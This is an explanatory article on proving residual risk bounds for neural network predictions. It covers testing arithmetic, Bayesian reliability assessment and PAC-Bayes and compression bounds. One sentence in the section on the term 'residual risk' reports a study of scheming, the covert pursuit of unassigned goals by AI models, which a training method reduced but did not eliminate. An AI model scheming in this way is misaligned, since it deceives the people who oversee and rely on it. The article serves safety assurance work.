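# Residual risk bounds for neural network predictions: what proving them would require and why they are open

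## What a residual risk bound says

A residual risk bound is a proved upper limit on how often a neural network's errors get past the safeguards around it, or on how much harm those errors do. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which a training procedure sets using examples. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a camera image, and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as "obstacle" or "clear". A regressor returns a quantity, such as the distance to the obstacle in metres. Both make mistakes on inputs that did not occur in training, and nobody can list those mistakes in advance. Engineers who put a network into a car or a medical device therefore add safeguards, such as a monitor that rejects doubtful inputs, a second sensor, or a person who can take over, but some errors still get through.

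### Risk

Let X be an input, Y its correct answer and f the trained network. X and Y are random, because nobody knows which situation will come next. They follow the operating distribution, the mixture of inputs and correct answers that the network meets in use. The risk of a classifier is its probability of error:

R(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

An exact match is too much to ask of a regressor, so the user fixes a tolerance τ, and the risk is the probability of missing by more than that:

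R(f) = P( |f(X) − Y| > τ )

If τ is 2 metres and the risk is 0.01, a distance estimator is off by more than 2 metres on one input in a hundred. Both formulas are special cases of a general definition, in which risk is the expected loss of a fixed model over the operating distribution. A loss is a number that measures the harm of a given answer. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of error.

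*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's risk as the sum of the probabilities of encountering each input it misclassifies in use, so errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones. The paper equates this sum with the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. It attributes part of the risk to imperfect training, part to the limits of the network's architecture, and the rest to the Bayes error. No amount of training removes the Bayes error, because it arises when the input doesn't determine the right answer, as when two people label the same blurred image differently. If a network has to answer every input, no valid upper bound on its risk can be lower than the Bayes error.

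### The bound

Nobody can compute R(f) directly, since the operating distribution is not written down anywhere. A proof can work from a sample of it, and the most that a sample allows is an inequality with a small chance of failure:

P( R(f) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f stands for the network together with its safeguards. The inequality contains two probabilities. The risk, which ε limits, is a probability over future inputs. The outer probability, which involves δ, is over the data used in the proof, because an unlucky sample may contain too few hard cases and make a bad network look good. If a hundred manufacturers each apply the same procedure to their own network with δ = 0.05, on average at most five of them will get a false certificate, and they will have no way to tell that it is false.

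Statisticians call statements of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. PAC theorems exist for systems that contain neural networks. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) contains one for a controlled system that could enter an unsafe state during a run. The theorem limits the probability of an unsafe run to a chosen value, with probability at least 1 − δ over two samples: a set of complete runs, and a set of observations taken at the moment when an unsafe run first goes wrong. The difficulty therefore lies in what has to go into the bound, not in its form.

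### What goes into the bound, and who supplies it

Someone who understands the possible harms has to define the loss. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake. Missing an obstacle can cause a collision, and braking without cause can also do severe harm. Assigning a loss of 1 to either mistake treats them as equally bad. A designer who wants a bound on missed obstacles alone must define a loss that counts only those mistakes before starting the proof.

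A residual risk bound also requires a definition of the correct answer. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains. If the specification omits people in wheelchairs from the class "pedestrian", a network can satisfy a very low bound and still miss all of them.

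Whoever runs the system knows its operating distribution only from past records. Rueß and Burton describe environments that no one can specify in full, where some conditions were unknown at design time and others change over the years. Simulation is a common substitute for the operating distribution. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) bound the true failure rate in situations that no formal proof covers. It is at most the failure frequency in simulation plus three errors: the sampling error, the effect of differences between the simulated and real machine, and the effect of differences between the simulated and real surroundings. More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error.

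Besides coming from the right distribution, the examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution without influence from the others. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, because each frame nearly repeats the last. They provide far less evidence than ten thousand frames from ten thousand different drives.

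A proof covers one network with fixed parameters, but Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of learned components as iterative, with continuous improvement as its goal. A manufacturer who retrains the network every month needs a new proof each time.

The last element is the safeguards. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network can reach the necessary guarantee on its own, and propose running it with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input and warns when the network is likely to be wrong. They note that a monitor that lets nothing through makes the network safe but ruins its performance. A residual risk figure therefore needs to come with the acceptance rate, which is the share of inputs the system answers, and to state whether the risk is a fraction of all inputs or only of the answered ones. If a monitor passes 800 images out of 1,000 and the network gets 4 of them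 wrong, the residual risk is 0.4% of all images, or 0.5% of the answered ones. If refusing to answer can itself cause harm, as when a car stops in a tunnel, the loss has to include that harm.

### "Residual" in safety engineering

The term "residual risk" comes from an older engineering practice, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains for readers in AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and an expected loss does the same if the loss grows with the damage. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. For example, a nuclear plant always carries some possibility of a radiological spill.

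A responsible party, the "risk owner" or "duty holder", then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets the owner stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, also requires the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk of a high-risk system, to be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no numerical limit.

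Two details of the older usage carry over to networks. First, Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added others. A company that sells a network can usually prove something only about the first kind. Second, residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified, according to a note in the information security standard ISO/IEC 27000 that the IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* entry reprints. A list of known hazards omits such risk, but a bound based on samples from real use includes it, because every error counts, whether or not anyone foresaw its cause.

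Writers on AI now use the term "residual risk" both loosely and strictly. Feakins and colleagues use it loosely, for the most capable general-purpose models. Their example is a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who reported that a training method reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of goals other than the assigned ones, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains may be a residual risk that the developer accepts, but its rate was measured only in tests, and no proof limits it elsewhere. A stricter definition comes from He and colleagues, who define residual risk as the probability that a scenario drawn from the operating distribution is unsafe. They ask for proof that this probability is below a threshold fixed in advance.

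The thresholds they cite are 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. A classifier's risk is a rate per input, so comparing it with these thresholds requires a separate argument for the conversion. For driverless cars they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of the respondents in a survey found acceptable. According to Rueß and Burton, what is safe enough depends on the societal context and the risks acceptable there, so statistics cannot determine which threshold to use. With a bound, the risk owner would at least know how high the residual risk could be, which is often not the case in present practice. Burton and Herd observe that safety arguments for learned components mix measurements with qualitative reasoning, so it is not always clear what level of residual risk the argument has established.

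### On average, for a group, for one input

An obstacle classifier receives 90% of its images by day and 10% by night. It errs on 0.5% of the day images and on 5.5% of the night images. Its overall risk is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

and a bound of 1% is true of it. This is a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over all inputs. For someone who travels only at night, the error rate is more than five times the certified one.

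A bound on the overall risk also limits the risk within each group, but only weakly for small groups. If the overall risk is at most ε and a group makes up a share p of the inputs, the risk within the group is at most ε/p. For the night images, this limit is 1% / 0.1 = 10%. For a group that makes up one in a thousand images, ε/p is 10, which gives no information because a probability can never exceed 1. This is a weakness of marginal guarantees, since rare situations are often the dangerous ones.

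A group guarantee gives each group its own limit. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that does this. It clusters recorded inputs by similarity, encloses each cluster in a "box", and uses the examples inside each box to derive a separate ε and δ for it. Each box needs enough examples for its own proof, and smaller boxes contain fewer examples.

The strongest guarantee applies to a single input, such as one image. A fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so if the image has one correct answer, the probability of error is either 0 or 1. Proving that it is at most 1% would then prove that the answer is right. If the image doesn't determine the answer, the probability can lie between 0 and 1, but the data are unlikely to contain the same image twice. Statisticians call guarantees for groups or single inputs conditional guarantees.

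How strong a guarantee a user needs depends on the rest of the system. Bensalem and colleagues consider an average over all inputs sufficient if the network's failures are uncorrelated with those of other components. Where they expect a correlation, they prefer a guarantee for each individual input. For example, heavy snow can blind a camera and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, and the camera's average error rate doesn't show that these problems occur together.

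### Estimates and uncertainty estimates

A measured error rate is an estimate of the risk and can be too low. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a network that recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. Because 480 is a modest number, the institute computes a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, given its assumptions, and takes the lower end, 96%. It then includes a measurement of the network's calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches observed frequency, and the cautious figure drops to about 95%. The cautious estimate of the share of missed signs is therefore about 5%, compared with the measured 2%.

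The cautious figures are closer to a bound than the 98%, but they are not bounds. They depend on a model of subjective belief, a particular way of combining the two measurements, and the assumption that the 480 signs resemble the signs on the road. The institute says a fuller calculation should account for further factors, including the quality of the data and of the environment's specification.

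An uncertainty estimate also differs from a residual risk bound. It is a number attached to one prediction, meant to be high when the prediction may be wrong. Many classifiers provide this information through a confidence score, such as 0.99 for the answer "clear", where a lower score means more uncertainty. The network computes the score from the same trained parameters as the answer, and nothing in that computation ensures that answers scored 0.99 are wrong 1% of the time. A monitor can still use the score to reject every image below some cut-off, and a proof can then limit the risk of the network and monitor together. That guarantee comes from the proof and its data, so it would hold even if the score were a poor one, but with more rejections or a higher ε.

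### What a usable bound has to satisfy

Five requirements follow from all this, and each attempt at a bound can be checked against them.

1. Validity. The limit follows from a proof whose assumptions hold in the case at hand, so that the procedure yields a false claim with probability at most δ.
2. A limit low enough to be useful. The claim "the risk is at most 1" is valid for every classifier and worthless.
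3. The right distribution. The limit applies to the inputs that the system meets in use, with its safeguards in place.
4. The right specification. The loss counts the errors that do harm, against answers that are in fact correct.
5. Sufficient strength. The guarantee holds on average, for each group or for the single input, according to what the user needs.

Each of these can be achieved in some setting, but researchers describe the combination as unsolved. Bensalem and colleagues write that existing works "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" and that practical methods for tight probabilistic guarantees are missing. In their own proposal, they leave to future work the step that would merge the limits for the boxes into one limit for the whole system. Two years later, He and colleagues still call the direction underexplored.

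In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) thinks engineers probably could not prove unconditionally safe operation even if they solved every problem of specification and verification, so he considers runtime safeguards crucial. Burton and Herd report disagreement over whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection, and no consensus in industry on which methods would suffice.

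## Counting failures on fresh data: the NASA argument of 1993

The simplest way to prove a residual risk bound is to run the finished system on inputs from its operating distribution and count the failures. The inputs have to come from a held-out test set, meaning labelled examples that the developers did not use to train or choose the network. The proof takes a few lines and works for any system, because it uses only the count. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software needs. They were writing about ordinary programs, but their arithmetic applies unchanged to neural networks.

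### A test without failures

Suppose a system with risk R handles n independent test inputs. It gets each one right with probability 1 − R, so it gets all of them right with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. If R is greater than ε, this probability is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who certifies "the risk is at most ε" only after a clean test will therefore certify a system that violates the limit with probability at most δ, provided that

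(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

For small ε, −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε, so taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

With δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3. A limit of 10⁻⁴ then requires about 30,000 failure-free trials, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires about 3 billion. With δ = 1%, ln(1/δ) rises to about 4.6.

If a monitor rejects a fifth of all images and the limit applies only to those that get an answer, the tester needs 37,500 images to get 30,000 answers.

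Far more than 5% of the certificates issued can be false, because the share depends on which systems are submitted for testing. If all the submitted systems are bad, every certificate issued is false.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, state that such numbers can be used only if the test inputs have exactly the same distribution as the future inputs. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Records of normal use never contain that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail on it, even though the two distributions differ only in that combination.

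The other main condition is that testers detect every failure. For a network, this means the labels must be correct. If testers notice only half the failures, a test of 30,000 images in which they detect none supports an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate instead of 10⁻⁴.

The rule also applies to language models. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean trials are enough for a limit of 1% at δ = 5%. A clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful output, gives a limit of 0.57%. But researchers chose those prompts, so the limit describes real use only if users send similar ones.

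### Tests with failures

If the system fails c times in n trials, the tester can still calculate a limit. For any candidate value of the risk, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing c failures or fewer. The upper limit is the value ε at which this probability has fallen to δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᶜ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Statisticians call the solution the exact binomial limit, or the Clopper-Pearson limit. For c = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure rule. At δ = 5% it leads to these test sizes:

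| Failures observed | Trials needed | For ε = 10⁻⁴ | For ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/ε | 30,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/ε | 47,400 | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/ε | 63,000 | 6.3 billion |
| 10 | 17.0/ε | 170,000 | 17 billion |

A single failure thus raises the number of trials needed by more than half, and even good systems are likely to produce one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure probability is half the permitted one. Such a system has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, the tester needs about 195,000 trials and can then tolerate 12 failures. The paper describes obtaining that many labelled examples as very time-consuming and recommends adding simulated tests.

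Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler alternative to the exact limit. If R̂ is the measured failure rate, then for any margin t

P( R ≥ R̂ + t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²). For a margin of 10⁻⁴ and δ = 5%, n is about 150 million trials, 5,000 times as many as the zero-failure rule requires for the same limit. The number is so large because the inequality must hold for every failure rate, including one half, where the failure count varies most. The count varies much less for a system that fails once in 10,000 inputs.

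At ordinary error rates, Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial method give similar upper limits. For a classifier with a measured error of 5% on 10,000 images, the limits are 6.2% and about 5.4%, respectively. Hoeffding's inequality also covers any loss between 0 and 1, including one that grades errors by the damage they do, while the exact method only works when each prediction is counted as right or wrong.

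### Choosing a model, retraining it and looking early

All these formulas assume one fixed system. Suppose a developer runs 100 candidate networks on the same 30,000 images and releases one that makes no errors. If each has a risk just above 10⁻⁴, each passes with probability 5%, and if their errors are unrelated, at least one passes with probability 99.4%. The remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates k, so that the chances of a false claim add up to at most δ. The zero-failure rule becomes

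n ≈ ln(k/δ) / ε

For 100 candidates, this means 76,000 images instead of 30,000, and for 1,000 candidates, it means 99,000. The number of images grows slowly because k appears inside a logarithm.

This correction works only for candidates that existed before anyone looked at the test results. If developers study the failures and retrain the network on them, the new network depends on the test set. In the extreme case, it has memorised all 30,000 answers and passes the test however high its risk is.

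Ordinary software has a similar problem with repairs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. They see a long run without failures after the repair as the only way to regain confidence. Retraining can change every parameter of a network at once, so the old test record is even weaker evidence about the new version. A manufacturer who retrains monthly and wants at most a 5% chance of issuing any false certificate in a year needs about 55,000 fresh labelled images each month for a limit of 10⁻⁴.

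Looking at the results early also makes a false certificate more likely. If a tester plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure and carries on to 47,400, a bad system gets two chances to pass, and the probability of a false certificate rises from 5% to 7.6%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a limit on a related quantity, the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This limit stays valid however often the tester checks it.

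Statisticians explain such limits with an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against new kinds of failure. The bets test whether the probability of a new kind of failure could be as high as u. Each run without one multiplies the money by 1 + λu, where λ is the stake, and each run with one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − u). If the true probability is u or more, the money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the tester can rule out a probability of u or more. Li and colleagues combine many stakes and starting times because the probability of a new kind of failure falls as testers discover more failures.

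On records of real coding agents, their limit was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated looks at the data. The limit doesn't cover failures of kinds already seen, which the developer is supposed to have fixed or planned for. It bounds the whole residual risk only if those failures no longer occur. If fixing them involves retraining, the fix changes the system under test.

### Why testing stops short of life-critical levels

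Butler and Finelli treat a program as a black box that fails on each input with the same probability p. If it receives K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

The main example in the 1993 argument is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. This corresponds to an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures or, at ten inputs a second, a failure probability per input of p = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. A test that reliably distinguishes an average of 10¹⁰ hours from 10⁹ needs three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

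The paper then examines possible ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another way is to combine several separately written programs, but the combined failure probability depends on whether they fail independently.

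Faster testing helps in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take only 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. A neural network can process stored images much faster than a camera delivers them, but testers still have to collect the images and establish the right answers. Simulation can supply both. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that checks the answers.

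The argument still allows proof of moderate risk limits. A company can label 30,000 images and prove a risk of at most 10⁻⁴ per image, but at ten images a second this allows 3.6 errors an hour. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, nobody could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on testing depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for, rejecting the view of readers who had taken figures like this as universal.

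The same calculation limits what tests of language models can show. Kaur finds that observing no harm in 100,000 trials shifts the odds from a given harm rate towards half that rate by less than a factor of two if the given rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

### What prior knowledge can add

The black-box argument ignores everything an engineer knows about a system besides its test record. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. It describes belief about the unknown failure rate λ by a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. Littlewood and Strigini first assume no knowledge, which they represent by a flat prior that favours no value of λ. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after t₀ hours without failure the posterior density is t₀e^(−λt₀). The probability of surviving another t hours is then

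∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours of testing without failure, there is an even chance of running a thousand more without failure. An even chance of running 10⁹ hours without failure therefore requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing.

They concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, so they ask what an expert would have to believe beforehand to reach a strong conclusion from a short test. Suppose the aim is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a test of only a thousand. Under one prior that achieves this, the chance is already 46% before the test begins, so the test adds only four percentage points.

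Experts can seldom justify a complete prior distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, that needs only part of one. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

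Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a network's risk is at most 10⁻⁵, and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The worst prior places the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁵, and the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁴, where a system that violates the limit has the best chance of passing. Write θ for the initial confidence, a for 10⁻⁵ and ε for 10⁻⁴. After n failure-free trials, the confidence that the risk is at most ε is at least

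θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ ]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 trials, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the initial confidence is only 50%, it takes 32,700 trials, so the prior knowledge doesn't reduce the number of trials. For a limit of 10⁻⁹, 90% initial confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ still requires 830 million trials. The 95% here is a degree of belief that is only as sound as the initial 90%, whereas the δ of a residual risk bound requires no belief about the system.

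Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) applied the method to deep networks, which have many layers, in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They suggest several kinds of partial knowledge about a classifier, including an upper limit on its expected risk and a stated confidence that the risk is below some value. For the second kind they propose formal verification, in which a tool can prove that a network gives the same answer everywhere within a small distance of a chosen input. If the answer in each such region is correct, and the regions cover all but a share ε of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the risk is at most ε. The assessor then lowers the confidence to allow for the possibility that the tool has a bug or that the right answer changes inside a region.

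Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a one-dimensional input and leave case studies to future work. An image has thousands of dimensions, and small regions around any realistic number of images would cover almost none of that space. Zhao and colleagues also list quantifying the assessor's confidence as an open challenge, and expect it to require expert judgement and experience with similar networks. For a new kind of network, assessors would have little such experience to draw on.

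Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that conservative assessment can require many more test demands. They consider the claim that a system has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands support the claim. In one of their examples, the assessor adopts only a partial prior, consisting of the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. In the worst case, the claim then requires 46,861 failure-free demands, or 52,320 demands if one of them fails. If the upper boundary is above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no number of successes can support the claim after a single failure. They write that for extremely low failure rates, the partial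 prior has to influence the result strongly, and that more research is needed to find situations that justify such a prior.

Most versions of the method also assume independent trials. Zhao and colleagues reported a belief that dependence has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but asked for further study. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows the assessor to doubt independence, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this to tests with some failures. According to Salako and Muhammad, such work has since shown that even small departures from independence can change the conservative result considerably. The dependence between consecutive video frames is much stronger than that.

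## Bounding error from the training data: from digit recognition to language models

A held-out test uses labelled examples that could have improved the network. A proof that needed only the training data would let a developer use every example both to train the network and to bound its risk. But training fits the network to these examples, so its error on them is usually lower than its risk. A bound from training data therefore has the form "risk ≤ training error + a penalty", and researchers have worked for decades to make the penalty small.

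### Why large networks get limits above 100%

The classical approach is uniform convergence. It limits the gap between training error and risk for every network that training could have produced, so it doesn't matter which one training picks. For a class of N networks, Hoeffding's inequality and a division of δ by N give

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

for all of them at once, where R̂(f) is the error of f on the n training examples. This is the correction for choosing among k candidates, with N in place of k. A network with 471,000 parameters of 32 bits each can take up to 2^(32 × 471,000) forms, so ln N is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 training images the penalty is 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Researchers call a limit of 100% or more vacuous, because it is true of any classifier.

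A subtler count is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that networks in the class can label in every possible way. For networks whose units output only a sign, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives a limit on the VC dimension that grows slightly faster than the number of parameters. The textbook describes parameter counting as often vacuous for modern networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, so a useful limit on error needs at least that many examples. They worked with MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A first layer of only 72 units has 72 × 784 = 56,448 weights, more than their 55,000 training images.

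A better count cannot fix this approach as long as the bound has to hold for every distribution. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of 472,000 parameters on MNIST images with random labels. It reached a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%, no better than guessing between two classes. A bound that depends only on the size of the class and holds for any distribution must also cover this case, so its penalty must be at least 50 percentage points, even for a network that has learned a real pattern.

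Other classical bounds are based on the size of the weights instead of their number. According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), such bounds often grow exponentially with the number of layers, or depend strongly on the size of the weights in each layer. In *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain computed one for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, and got an error limit of 3.8 × 10²¹ percent.

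### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the size of the class with the distance that training moves the network from a starting point chosen in advance. It applies to a randomised network, which has a probability distribution Q over its weights and draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. The version that Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use for their certificates is

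kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ over n i.i.d. training examples, for all distributions Q simultaneously. Its terms are as follows.

- R̂(Q) is the training error and R(Q) the risk, both averaged over the random weights.
- P, the prior, is another distribution over the weights, fixed before anyone looks at the data that the bound uses.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as training moves Q away.
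- kl(q‖r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) is the same divergence for two biased coins. The upper limit on the risk is the largest r for which the inequality holds.

A PAC-Bayes prior P is a reference distribution, not a belief like the priors in the Bayesian calculations for tested software. A badly chosen P makes KL large and the limit useless, but the limit is still valid.

The divergence also explains why a network with millions of parameters can get a small penalty. Researchers usually choose normal distributions with independent weights for P and Q, so KL is a sum over the weights. A weight whose distribution is unchanged by training adds nothing. A weight whose mean moves by one standard deviation of the prior, with the same spread as before, adds one half. The penalty therefore comes only from weights that training has to move or set precisely. If the network still works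 with noise added to its weights, Q can be broad, which usually brings it closer to P.

Suppose n is 60,000, KL is 5,000, δ is 5% and the training error is 2%. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2, and the right-hand side is 5,009.2 / 60,000 = 0.0835. kl(0.02 ‖ r) reaches 0.0835 when r is about 13.4%. Nearly all of the penalty comes from KL rather than δ. By comparison, 200 errors on a held-out set of 10,000 images, a sixth as many examples, give an exact binomial limit of about 2.2%.

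### From two hidden units to certificates near the test error

Langford and Caruana made the first attempt on a neural network in 2001. In *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, they trained a network with only two hidden units on 100 synthetic examples, each with 25 input values, one of which was related to the answer. They measured how much noise each weight tolerated before training accuracy fell by 5%, and built Q from these tolerances. The resulting limit was below 100%, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available limit for a fixed network. It applied to a distribution over networks and not to the network they trained, which explains the "(Not)" in the title.

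Measuring one weight at a time fails for large networks because most single weights have almost no effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent, the standard training method, to minimise the bound itself. They took a network trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, gave each weight a mean and a variance, and adjusted both to balance training error against KL. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights.

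For seven networks trained this way, the results included:

| Parameters | Labels | KL | Limit on the risk | Test error of the randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 471,000 | true | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 2,384,000 | true | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 472,000 | random | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% |

Using five times as many parameters raised the KL divergence by only two thirds. Random labels made it about 40 times higher, because memorising arbitrary answers requires many weights to be set precisely. PAC-Bayes therefore distinguishes learning from memorising, which a parameter count cannot do. Its bound on the error was still poor compared with the limit of around 3% from held-out data.

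Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues closed most of that gap. They trained networks to classify all ten digits, using formulas that approximate the bound more closely when the risk is small. With a random prior, a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, got a limit of 21.7%. When they trained the prior on half of the data and computed the bound on the other half, the limit fell to 1.55%, and the test error was 1.04%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a 15-layer network whose prior was trained on 70% of the training data got a limit of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

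These results depend mostly on the learned prior. For the digits, the prior network already had a test error of 1.04%, and further training on the bound barely changed it. The other 30,000 images served almost as a held-out set. If the prior network has the same error rate on them, a plain held-out bound on its error is about 1.1%, lower than the 1.55% from PAC-Bayes. That bound would also apply to a fixed network instead of a randomised one.

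Differential privacy makes it possible to learn the prior without setting data aside. A differentially private training method limits how much any single example can influence the result, so the prior can depend on the same data that the bound uses, provided the bound includes a correction. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses this approach to obtain error bounds below 100% on MNIST for networks with more parameters than training examples.

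### Models with a short description

Compression bounds apply the same idea to a fixed network. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a code that assigns every possible network a string of bits, as a file format does. A network f with a description of L(f) bits then receives a share δ × 2^(−L(f)) of the permitted chance of failure. In any code where no string is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for all networks at once,

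R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The formula for N networks is the special case in which all descriptions are equally long. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1.2 million training images. To keep the penalty to 10 percentage points with that many images, the whole network has to fit into about 34,600 bits, or 4.3 kilobytes, whereas image classifiers usually take up megabytes.

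Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) used standard compression software to get the first error limits below 100% on ImageNet, for a small network called MobileNet. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the MNIST limit from Zhou and colleagues as about 46%, for a network with a test error of about 1%. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) lowered the MNIST limit to 11.6% by letting the weights vary only within a small random subspace, so that a short list of coordinates describes them all, and rounding the coordinates coarsely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) cites an ImageNet limit of 40.9% from the same work.

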